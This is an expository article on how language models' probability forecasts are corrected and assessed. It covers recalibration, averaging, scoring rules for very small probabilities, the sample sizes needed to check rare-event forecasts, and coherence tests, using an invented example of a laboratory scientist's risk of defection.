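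The wording of the prompt also matters. Murphy tried to update forecasts with Bayes' rule, as the LEAP system does. When he asked a model directly how strongly a search result supported the event, the answers were inflated and often pointed the wrong way. He got better results by using two separate prompts to ask how typical the search result would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, if the event were going to happen and if it were not. Even then, the forecasts were less accurate than those the model produced by reading the evidence and writing a probability. Alur and colleagues also found that simple changes to the prompt did little to reduce hedging, so rewording does not reliably fix miscalibration.

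A language model's probability may depend on the order and layout of the evidence, whereas an ideal forecaster's would not, since Bayes' rule gives the same result in any order. Murphy had models keep a running summary of the evidence for and against the event while they searched. On market questions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 5.3 points on the Brier Index but did not help GPT-5.4. The summary may have made the evidence easier to weigh or led the model to better searches, and the experiment could not separate the two.

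### Variation between runs and models

Murphy gives an example of how far repeated runs can diverge. After President Trump ordered the Gulf of Mexico to be renamed, one system forecast five times whether the website WorldAtlas would display "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts had a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. In one run, the model lowered its estimate to 5% after the first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail, then raised it to 65% when it read that Google Maps had changed its label. It ended at 28%, after concluding that WorldAtlas used static map images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The model missed this in the other four runs, and WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

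Forecasts for this question varied unusually widely between runs. On market questions in general, the standard deviation between Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs averaged 9.4 percentage points, and the running summary reduced it to 3.0. Such a spread is tolerable for a forecast of 60%, but for a forecast of 0.5%, a spread of even one point is twice the estimate.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the prompt. Alur and colleagues ran the same search system with different models on questions from heavily traded markets. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.1485 with GPT-4o, 0.1412 with GPT-5 and 0.1242 with o3, so o3 was more accurate than GPT-5 even though it is older.

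### Averaging and recalibration

Dai and colleagues tested several remedies on the same 1,614 questions, so the gains are easy to compare. The table shows Brier scores, with each remedy applied alone to the unmodified model.

| Remedy | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (stated probability) | 0.146 | 0.158 | 0.185 |
| Mean of several runs | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.169 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
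| Training on resolved outcomes | not tested | 0.137 | 0.157 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.125 | 0.133 | 0.137 |

Averaging several runs is the simplest remedy. The table uses three runs for Claude and ten for the Qwen models. Alur and colleagues found that most of the gain came from the first five runs, with small further gains up to 15.

Having another model read all the answers and choose the best can be less accurate than taking the mean. In Alur and colleagues' test, where lower scores are better, the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140, while a model that picked one of the ten scored 0.1191 and a model that wrote its own forecast after reading them scored 0.1168. The models gave too much weight to outliers. The AIA Forecaster's supervising model, which can run new searches, scored 0.1125, but when Murphy tried a similar method, it did worse than the mean.

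Recalibration uses a system's past errors to correct its new forecasts. The analyst collects old forecasts whose outcomes are known, finds the formula that would have improved them most, and applies it to new ones. The usual formula is logistic and works on the odds. If *p* is the original forecast and *p*′ the corrected one, then

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*

A value of *a* above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, which corrects hedging, and a value between 0 and 1 moves them towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. The number *b* shifts all forecasts up or down.

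Alur and colleagues set *a* to √3, or about 1.73, a value from earlier theoretical work, and *b* to 0. A forecast of 70% then changes as follows:

1. The odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.847.
2. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.468.
3. Converting back gives odds of 4.34, which is a probability of 81%.

Raising a forecast from 70% to about 81% reduces the squared error from 0.090 to 0.035 if the event happens, but increases it from 0.490 to 0.660 if it does not. The change therefore lowers the average squared error only if more than about 76% of the events given 70% happen.

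Recalibration improved Alur and colleagues' score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For another 2026 model, Kimi K2.5, recalibration added 0.7 points on the Brier Index when the prompt included market prices and 1.5 points when it did not. The difference makes sense because market prices are already partly calibrated, so a forecast that starts from one needs less correction.

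Averaging and recalibration correct different errors. Averaging raised Qwen3-32B's AUC from 0.661 to 0.700, so the model got better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Recalibration left AUC at 0.661 because it moves forecasts without changing their order. But it was much better at correcting the percentages, reducing Claude's expected calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034, compared with 0.100 for averaging.

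### Training on outcomes and the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Another remedy, which takes more resources, is to train the model itself on questions whose outcomes are known. Chandak and colleagues used a program to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 such questions. For each question, the model produces several forecasts, a scoring rule rates them against the outcome, and training makes the better ones more likely. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer in their text. Training on questions with these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of reasoning about the event.

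In Dai and colleagues' test, the finished model had a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.185 for the Qwen3-8B model it started from, and about half the expected calibration error. Calibration also improved on science and general-knowledge questions unrelated to forecasting. The Qwen3-32B result in the table comes from a different team, which trained its model on 5,120 questions.

In May 2026, Dai and colleagues published their own remedy, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. This small language model reads the question along with the larger model's forecast, so it can correct a forecast about an election differently from one about a product launch. It outputs a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The mean of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is.

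The curve is built from Beta distributions, each with two parameters, *α* and *β*, and a mean of *α* / (*α* + *β*). A distribution with parameters 3 and 2 has a mean of 60%, as does one with parameters 30 and 20, but their standard deviations are 20 and 7 percentage points. The calibrator can't learn the right width from outcomes alone, because both curves get the same score from a single yes-or-no outcome. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained it to match the spread of human forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket.

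The calibrator had the best Brier score for every model in the table, and it raised Claude's AUC from 0.723 to 0.742, which plain recalibration can't do. The width of the curve also predicted errors better than the models' own statements of confidence. But much simpler recalibration produced most of Claude's gain, reducing its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. Training with human forecasts as well as outcomes improved the score only from 0.128 to 0.125.

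### Where the corrections stop applying

All of the fitted corrections are based on questions that have resolved, and they can fail even on new questions that look similar. Dai and colleagues took corrections fitted to Metaculus and Polymarket questions and applied them to 3,208 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. For Qwen3-32B, logistic recalibration worsened the expected calibration error from 0.097 to 0.148. Training the model on outcomes also worsened its Brier score, from 0.238 to 0.258, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped, lowering the score to 0.228. When Alur and colleagues fitted their formula to a different question set instead of using √3, the correction still helped, but the gain shrank by almost half.

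Kalshi questions are still public, short-term and easy to settle. A question about a professional's defection is much further from the training data, and there are no outcomes of that kind to fit a correction to. Tiwari and colleagues' method fits one correction to all resolved questions and another to each source of questions. The correction for a source with *n* resolved questions gets a weight of *n* / (*n* + 50), which is half at 50 questions and zero when there are none. The system would therefore correct a defection forecast using only questions about elections, share prices and other unrelated topics.

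The choice of correction formula alone could decide the result. With *a* set to √3, the logistic formula turns a forecast of 0.5% into about 0.01%, or 1 in 9,600. The version that Dai and colleagues used works on the probability itself instead of the odds, so it gives almost the same result for all forecasts near zero. With plausible made-up coefficients (a slope of 4 and an intercept of −3), it turns both 0.5% and 0.05% into about 4.8%. The two formulas' results for 0.5% differ by a factor of more than 400, and we can't check which is closer because no question about defection has been resolved.

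## Why very small probabilities are hard to check

The model's 0.5% would be hard to check even if the question about the professional were precise enough to resolve. At probabilities this low, a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of 100 with almost no effect on their score, and detecting the error can take thousands of resolved questions.

### What a good record between 10% and 90% leaves open

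Superforecasters became known through tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011. The organizers wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial, so they chose events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, say that nobody has tested whether the same selection and training would produce good forecasts of much rarer events. They expect the benefit to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but they don't know how quickly.

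The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues dismissed forecasting tournaments as a way to assess extreme risks. Tetlock and colleagues replied that anyone who decides which catastrophes to prepare for already relies on rough probabilities, so it is worth trying to improve them. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that anyone has succeeded in improving them.

An overall calibration check can easily miss errors in the smallest forecasts. Suppose 1,000 forecasts fall between 0 and 10%, the lowest bin on many calibration charts. In 900 cases the forecaster says 5%, which is correct. In the other 100 the forecaster says 0.01%, but the true probability is 1%. The average forecast is 4.5%, and about 4.6% of the events happen. The gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, although 100 of the forecasts are too low by a factor of 100.

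Höltgen defines calibration more broadly than most researchers do, requiring the forecasts for any chosen set of events to add up to the number of events that happen. This allows an assessor to pool forecasts of different sizes, but 100 forecasts of 0.01% add up to 0.01, which no whole number of events can match. The set has to be far larger for the comparison to be informative.

Weather forecasters have much more data, but their models still have trouble with extremes. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) reports that state-of-the-art models of UK wind speeds were not calibrated for extreme winds. Changing the training objective improved calibration for extreme winds but made it somewhat worse for ordinary winds. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested general-purpose models that forecast time series. Models that were overconfident overall tended to be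 worse towards the extremes, but the test went only as far as the 10% and 90% points of each forecast. The paper left 0.1% to future work.

### How the scores behave near zero

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.00001 (1 in 100,000) and a forecaster says 0.001 (1 in 1,000). The expected Brier score is worse than that of a perfect forecast by the square of the difference:

(0.001 − 0.00001)² = 0.00099² ≈ 0.00000098

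This penalty is about one millionth, roughly the same as for saying 50.1% when the true probability is 50%. The AIA Forecaster's narrow lead over the superforecasters, 0.003, was about 3,000 times as large.

The logarithmic score penalizes the same mistake more. If *q* is the true probability and *p* the forecast, the expected penalty is

*q* ln(*q* / *p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*))

Here the two terms are −0.000046 and 0.000990, so the penalty is about 0.00094, roughly 960 times the Brier penalty. The table also shows the results when the two numbers are swapped and when the forecast is zero.

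| True probability | Forecast | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00000098 | 0.00094 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00000098 | 0.0036 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0092 |
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.0001 | infinite |

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) points out that the Brier score treats overestimates and underestimates of the same absolute size alike. A risk assessor usually would not, because overestimating a danger by a factor of 100 may waste money, while underestimating it by the same factor may leave people unprotected.

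*The problem with the Brier score* (2004) mainly objects that the score can reward a forecaster for calling a possible event impossible, as the last two rows show. The paper concludes that nobody should use the Brier score to evaluate forecasting systems. That seems too strong for events with mid-range probabilities, but it is a fair warning about rare events.

The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, or of 100% if it doesn't. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) analysed 888,328 forecasts from the intelligence tournaments, and 19% of them were exactly 0% or 100%. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers changed these to 1% and 99% before calculating logarithmic scores, so those scores can't distinguish a forecast of 0% from one of 1%.

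A larger penalty also doesn't make the error show up sooner. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 1,000 on 3,000 questions, another says 1 in 100,000, and none of the events happens. The second forecaster's total logarithmic score is better by 2.97, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of the lower number. If just one event had happened, the second forecaster would have been behind by about 1.6.

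*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) notes that constant forecasts can score well when one outcome is much more common than the other. Rare events are the extreme case. If 1 event in 1,000 happens, a forecaster who always gives a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001.

### How many forecasts a check requires

The rule of three gives a quick estimate of how much an absence of events can prove. If each of *n* independent events has probability *p*, the chance that none of them happens is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

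1. (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 forecasts with no event, an analyst can exclude rates above about 1%. Excluding 0.1% takes about 3,000.

This only rules out higher rates. The analyst must observe some events to confirm that a stated probability is about right. With ten events, the 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about half the observed rate to nearly twice it.

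| Rate | Forecasts without an event needed to exclude it | Forecasts needed to expect ten events |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a model gives 300 events a probability of 0.01% each and none of them happens. Its record is perfect, but it is also compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. With 600 events, a perfect record would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.5%, the probability in the question about the professional.

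Existing test sets are small by this standard. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) scored models on 300 questions, sampled from 1,531 on Kalshi, and some categories had only one to four questions. Even if all 1,531 had been about rare events and none of those events had happened, the results would have ruled out only rates above 0.2%. On the same assumptions, ForecastBench, which issues about 13,000 questions a year, would need more than two years to rule out rates above 0.01%.

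A single event may be enough to reveal an underestimate. If a model gives a probability of 0.001% for each of 3,000 questions and the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the events will happen. The model's forecasts imply only a 3% chance. However, the analyst still needs the 3,000 questions to have a good chance of catching the error.

These figures assume that the events are independent. An analyst could write 3,000 questions by asking whether each of 3,000 banks will fail this year, but many failures would have the same cause, such as a financial crisis. A year with few or no failures would therefore be much weaker evidence about the risk than 3,000 independent results. The same applies to rare events that all depend on the same new technology or war.

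### A score designed for rare outputs

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) proposes a score for very small probabilities, the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. The paper concerns rare outputs of language models, not events in the world. In its test, the task is to estimate how often a small model, given random text of a certain kind, will rank one particular token as the most likely to come next. The true rates were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Earlier researchers had measured them by running the models on about 4.3 billion (2<sup>32</sup>) random inputs.

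The loss adds up the error between the true probability *q* and the estimate *p*:

loss = ∫<sub>*q*</sub><sup>*p*</sup> (*t* − *q*) / (*t* + *ε*)<sup>*α*</sup> d*t*

When *α* is 0, this loss is half the squared error. A higher *α* penalizes errors near zero more heavily. The small constant *ε* keeps the loss finite if the estimate is exactly zero. To compare events of different rarity, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by *q*<sup>*α* − 2</sup>. The result depends almost entirely on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a hundredfold error receives about the same penalty at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in a billion.

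*α* determines how much worse an underestimate scores than an overestimate. When *ε* is negligible and *α* is 1.5, estimates 100 times too high and 100 times too low both score 16.2. Raising *α* to 2 changes the overestimate's score to 3.6 and the underestimate's to 94.4.

This choice changed which estimation method performed best. At 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method did best on two of the three models and tied on the third. At 2, an older method did better because it tended to overestimate, so it avoided much of the heavy penalty for underestimates.

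Forecasters of world events can't use the full loss, because they never learn *q*, only whether the event happened. Replacing *q* with the outcome, 1 or 0, would still give a strictly proper score. But forecasters would lose the adjustment for rarity, which also requires *q*, and would need as many resolved questions as before. An assessor can still measure errors in small probabilities as ratios, and decide before comparing forecasts how much worse an underestimate would be than an overestimate.

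### How people estimate tiny probabilities

People can usefully distinguish between small probabilities, at least down to a few percent. Friedman and colleagues tested this by rounding tournament forecasts to the midpoints of seven bins and measuring how much accuracy fell. In the lowest bin, 0 to 14%, rounding made the superforecasters' Brier scores 86% worse on average, compared with 1.8% in the middle bin. Among all forecasters, rounding in the lowest bin made scores 3.4% worse on average but slightly improved the median. Most forecasters' small probabilities therefore contained much less information than the superforecasters'.

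Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with "very small probabilities", but his example was the difference between 5% and 2%. The study doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

People often treat a very unlikely event as impossible but give it too much weight when asked to think about it, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), written with the Forecasting Research Institute. A survey about a rare catastrophe may therefore inflate the estimates it collects.

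The answer format can have an enormous effect. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) introduced the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. In a survey connected with the tournament, 912 college graduates estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, members of the same sample instead filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning.

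| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The follow-up asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of percentages, and it also added ten examples. Percentages may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, but the examples may also have lowered the answers, since some were extremely unlikely events. To separate the effects, researchers would have to show the same examples to people who answer in percentages, and also ask for "1 in X" without such unlikely examples. Neither set of answers is necessarily closer to the truth.

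Experts and superforecasters may be less sensitive to the format, since many had thought about these risks before or were used to working with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter. In the tournament, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among experts in the field and 0.38% among superforecasters, so a tenfold effect of format would be larger than the disagreement between the two groups. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much through discussion in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

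In 2023, the institute planned to test whether good forecasters can tell a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%. It would check whether their answers contradict each other and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the truth is known. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. There appear to be no published results from these tests.

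### What this means for language models

There is no known adequate test of language models on low-probability questions either. The nearest evidence comes from general benchmarks such as Prophet Arena, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used to score models on 1,367 resolved events. OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. This is a good sign for ordinary forecasting, but it doesn't show whether very small probabilities are accurate, because the lowest bin groups a forecast of 8% with one of 0.01%.

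It is also unclear which answer format works best for a model. Models learned to write probabilities from human text, so they may share the human sensitivity to format, but this is a guess. An assessor can test for this by asking the same model for a percentage and for "1 in X" in separate conversations, with and without examples. If the answers differ by a factor of 100, averaging more runs in one format will not show which answer is closer to the truth.

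## What can be tested when the event never resolves

No outcome will show whether 0.5% was a good answer about the professional, but an assessor can still compare it with the model's other answers, new evidence and measured quantities. These comparisons are more useful for finding bad estimates than for confirming good ones, and they work better for some kinds of question than for others.

### Four kinds of question

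A question about defection can take four forms, which differ in what would settle them.

| Kind | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of an event that will be observed | Will a court convict any of a country's licensed laboratory staff of deliberate misuse by the end of 2031? | Court records |
| Conditional forecast | Will a court do so if the government stops repeating background checks next year? | Court records, but only if the government stops the checks |
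| Counterfactual | Would a scientist convicted in 2024 have defected if a colleague had reported early warning signs? | Nothing |
| Latent rate | How many staff per 100,000 would defect each year if pay, checks and workload stayed as they are? | A very large number of cases under those conditions |

A conditional forecast covers all cases where its condition comes true, whatever the reason, so it doesn't show what would happen if somebody deliberately caused the condition. For example, governments might relax background checks mainly where there has been little trouble, so convictions could be rare in those countries even if relaxing the checks increases the risk.

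*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests language models on this difference with invented records of 500 batteries. Of the batteries technicians charged slowly, 59.8% kept most of their capacity. But the technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from a newer production line, which lasted longer anyway. If they had charged all 500 slowly, the figure would have been 52.6%. The seven models tested almost always got such questions right. On one set of records, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each gave the observed rate when asked what would happen if every battery were charged the same way.

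A counterfactual changes something that has already happened. The convicted scientist did defect, so nobody can observe what the same person would have done after an early report. Researchers who study imagined conditions must therefore score something other than the outcome. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) scores time-series forecasts on whether they fit both the past data and the imagined condition. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) scores the causal explanations in answers to 220 open-ended what-if questions. Such scores can expose a bad argument, but a well-argued answer may still be wrong.

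Lorenz and Fritz point out that a latent rate is hard to check because a single outcome is consistent with many rates. If one ransomware attack on a hospital succeeds, that is weak evidence that such attacks succeed 80% of the time rather than 20%. The success is four times as likely under the higher rate, but it doesn't rule out the lower one.

Even years of data leave a wide range of plausible rates for a rare event. If one person defects among 100,000 staff over ten years, the 95% interval for the yearly rate per person runs from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. That calculation assumes that conditions stayed the same for all ten years. An assessor who changes an assumption, for example by supposing that staff have help from AI, is asking about a different rate, for which there may be no cases.

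### The argument from a good record

Someone who trusts a model's number for a hypothetical event is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. Language models are accurate on questions that resolve.
2. Answering a hypothetical question takes the same skill.
3. So a model's answers to hypothetical questions deserve similar trust.

ForecastBench and the Metaculus tournaments support the first premise, at least for public events over weeks or months. The second is only partly true, because the two kinds of question differ in important ways. Both require a forecaster to choose a reference class, find a base rate and adjust it for the details of the case, and a model that couldn't do this for an election probably couldn't do it for a defection.

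Tournament organizers choose uncertain events that will soon be settled, and a habit that works on those events may fail on others. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier models tended to guess that most events would not happen. In many forecasting datasets most events don't happen, so this habit can earn a good score without any skill. It would also produce a low probability for the professional, but it would not help a model choose between 0.5% and 0.005%.

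Hypothetical questions also give developers no outcomes to use in correcting a system, so a system that answers them badly can keep doing so without anyone noticing.

Models also have little good source text to learn from. For defection, they have a few notorious cases, a lot of commentary and many thrillers. A model's probability could be too high because hardly anyone writes about scientists who never defect, or too low because employers keep some cases quiet.

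The answer also depends more on how the assessor describes the scenario when the scenario is invented. A model can look up facts about a real election that the question leaves out, but an invented scientist has only the facts in the prompt. If the prompt mentions debts, the model has to assume how large they are and whether anyone has noticed them. As Höltgen argues, every probability depends on which features of a situation the prediction method takes into account. Forecasters gradually learn which features matter for real events. But two descriptions of an invented scientist can lead to very different probabilities, and no data will show which description was better.

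A defender of the models can reply that people's estimates of such events are also untested. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved, and security experts get no feedback on attacks that never happen, yet governments use their estimates. Anyone who rejects the model's 0.5% because it has no record on such questions should also reject an expert's 0.5%.

It would be unreasonable to demand a track record from models when no person has one either. But that doesn't show that a model's estimate is as good as an expert's. A security officer who has dealt with worrying cases at several laboratories knows things that nobody has published. Several such officers will also make partly different mistakes, while repeated runs of one model will share many of theirs. If neither the officers nor the model have a relevant record, an assessor should be less sure of both.

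One practical advantage of models is that an analyst can ask them hundreds of related questions in separate conversations, so that no answer influences the next. A person would remember the earlier answers and try to match them.

### Answers that contradict each other

Probabilities are coherent if they obey the rules of probability. Three of these rules are easy to check:

- An event and its negation have probabilities that add up to 1.
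- Two events together are no likelier than either one alone.
- Joint and conditional probabilities agree: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

If a set of answers breaks the rules of probability, at least one of them must be wrong, and the analyst can see this without waiting for an outcome. The statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that anyone who offers bets at probabilities that break these rules can be made to lose money whatever happens.

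Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a model that forecast a share's return. It gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bets at these odds on the small fall, on the small rise and against the combined event, with each bet paying a third of a dollar if it wins, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the share does.

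In this invented example, an assessor asks a model six questions about a laboratory scientist's next five years, each in a new conversation.

| Event | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| The scientist develops a serious grievance against the employer | 10% |
| The scientist defects, given a grievance | 4% |
| The scientist defects, given no grievance | 0.2% |
| The scientist develops a grievance and defects | 0.8% |
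| The scientist defects | 0.5% |
| The scientist does not defect | 98% |

Each answer looks plausible on its own, but together they break all three rules:

1. The chances of defecting and not defecting add up to 98.5%.
2. Defecting with a grievance (0.8%) is likelier than defecting at all (0.5%).
3. A 10% chance of a grievance times a 4% chance of defection gives 0.4%, half of the 0.8% that the model stated.

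The assessor could easily have missed the problem, because the first three answers imply an overall chance of defection of 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 0.2% = 0.58%, close to the stated 0.5%.

The assessor can also make the answers coherent in several ways. If the first three are right, the chance of defection is 0.58%. If the 0.8% is right and the 4% is wrong, it is 0.98%. If the 98% is right, it is 2%. The arithmetic doesn't show which of these figures is closest to the truth.

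### What the coherence experiments found

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested forecasters built on eight language models of the time. They generated related questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, and asked each question separately. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its negation. The table shows four of the ten checks, with results for platform questions first and news questions second.

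| Check | Failures by OpenAI's o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score across forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| The probability of two events together is possible given their separate probabilities | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Joint and conditional probabilities agree | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |

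A high positive correlation means forecasters with worse contradictions also had worse Brier scores. The conditional check was a good guide to accuracy on both sets, while the negation check was unreliable. All ten checks combined had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49. However, the sample of forecasters was small, and better models tend to be better at many things. Error rates on a multiple-choice general knowledge exam had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so the combined checks were only a slightly better guide than the exam.

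The best current models can be much more coherent, although they were tested differently. Potash gave seven models short sets of records, such as news reports from sources with known track records. Each model estimated the chance of an event directly. In separate conversations, it also estimated the chance that one source was careful, and the chance of the event if that source was careful and if it was not. Potash calculated a second answer from these estimates. The two answers differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. They differed more for Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and these differences remained when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging more runs would not remove them.

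A large gap between the two answers also signaled inaccuracy. In every model, the direct answer's average error was at least twice as large when the gap was large as when it was small. But the calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 39% to 49% of all cases, depending on the model, so an assessor who finds a contradiction can't simply use the calculated answer instead.

Andrews and Sarkar measured the profit a bettor could guarantee from 15 models' forecasts of share returns. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. The more coherent models were usually more accurate too, but Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, so models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in coherence.

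They also asked GPT-OSS-120B about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. Nobody could yet score these forecasts, but the profit rose from 0.2 cents to between 0.7 and 0.8 cents. It also rose when questions linked two shares or several days. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt could increase it tenfold. When they instead asked all 14 questions about a share's next day in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared.

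A model given several related questions together can make its answers consistent without having any more information about the event. This may help explain why most models had excellent coherence in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, which compared outcomes listed under the same event. An assessor looking for contradictions should therefore ask the questions separately.

A well-calibrated model can still be incoherent, because calibration is an average over many cases and tests usually include only one form of each question. Li, He and Li (2026) checked this in *Beyond Calibration* with questions about which of three labels fits a text. They tested Jev, a commercial model that its developer trained to give calibrated probabilities. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 100%, but the totals were off by 6 percentage points on average. The open model Qwen3.8-27B was off by 12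 points when it stated percentages and by 29 when the researchers used its word probabilities. Based on its word probabilities, it rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

Making forecasts more coherent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their coherence on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved.

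Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster on ForecastBench questions. They generated related questions for each one and trained a smaller model to reconcile the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the size of the contradictions by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Two simpler methods removed every contradiction. A purely mathematical adjustment improved the Brier score by 2.8%, while asking a model without the special training to reconcile the forecasts made it 4.0% worse.

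A forecaster can be coherent but useless. One that answers 50% to everything passes several of Paleka and colleagues' checks, including the one for negation. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. These forecasts are absurd but consistent with each other.

These experiments are of limited use for rare events. Potash kept the true probabilities of the events between 10% and 90%, because answers close to zero would look coherent almost automatically. Paleka and colleagues' measure is stricter near zero than a simple difference, but it would still pass the invented answers of 0.5% for defecting and 98% for not defecting. The second answer implies a 2% chance of defecting, four times the first, yet the pair scores about 0.005, half the threshold for failure.

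### Evidence, known quantities and experts

Coherence tests compare a model's answers only with each other. Lorenz and Fritz add tests that connect the answers to the world, and their own panels of language models largely passed. In their view, an assessor should use a model's estimates only if they respond sensibly to evidence and the model is accurate on similar quantities that can be verified. They treat agreement with experts and good reasoning as supporting evidence.

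An analyst can test how an estimate responds to evidence by changing one fact in the prompt and asking again. Suppose the question is whether a scientist will misuse access to a laboratory. The estimate should fall if the scientist loses that access, and it should stay the same if the scientist's favourite food changes. If it stays the same in the first case or changes in the second, it isn't based on the evidence in the prompt. But an estimate can move in the right direction from a bad starting point. After reading about a grievance, one model might double its estimate from 0.5% to 1%, and another from 0.005% to 0.01%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 100, so at least one is far from the truth.

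For the test on known quantities, Lorenz and Fritz used the success rates of AI systems on published cybersecurity tasks. They hid one rate at a time and had the models estimate it from the others. An assessor of defection could do something similar with recorded rates of embezzlement by accountants or theft by hospital staff, provided the figures weren't in the model's training data. If the model's estimates are badly wrong, the assessor has no reason to trust its probability of defection.

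A good result is harder to interpret because the assessor has to judge how similar the tested quantity is to the hypothetical one. Embezzlement has usable records partly because it is much more common than using a laboratory to cause serious harm. Embezzlers probably also have different motives. A model could estimate rates of workplace crime accurately and still be wrong about the probability of laboratory misuse by a factor of 100.

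If a model disagrees with experts, the assessor has a reason to compare their explanations, but the disagreement doesn't disqualify the model, since the experts may be wrong or may have understood the question differently. Agreement with experts is modest support at best, because the model may have learned its number from their published work. Agreement is more informative if the experts gave their estimates after the model's training data ended and the model could not look them up.

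Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that none of this is final proof. Suppose the assessor repairs the invented answers by keeping the first three, then divides the chances of defection with and without a grievance by 100. The overall chance of defection falls from 0.58% to 0.0058%, but the new answers are just as coherent. A grievance still makes defection 20 times as likely, so the response to evidence looks the same. The model's estimates of embezzlement and theft don't change either. Experts might prefer one figure to the other, but they have hardly any more cases to learn from than the model does.

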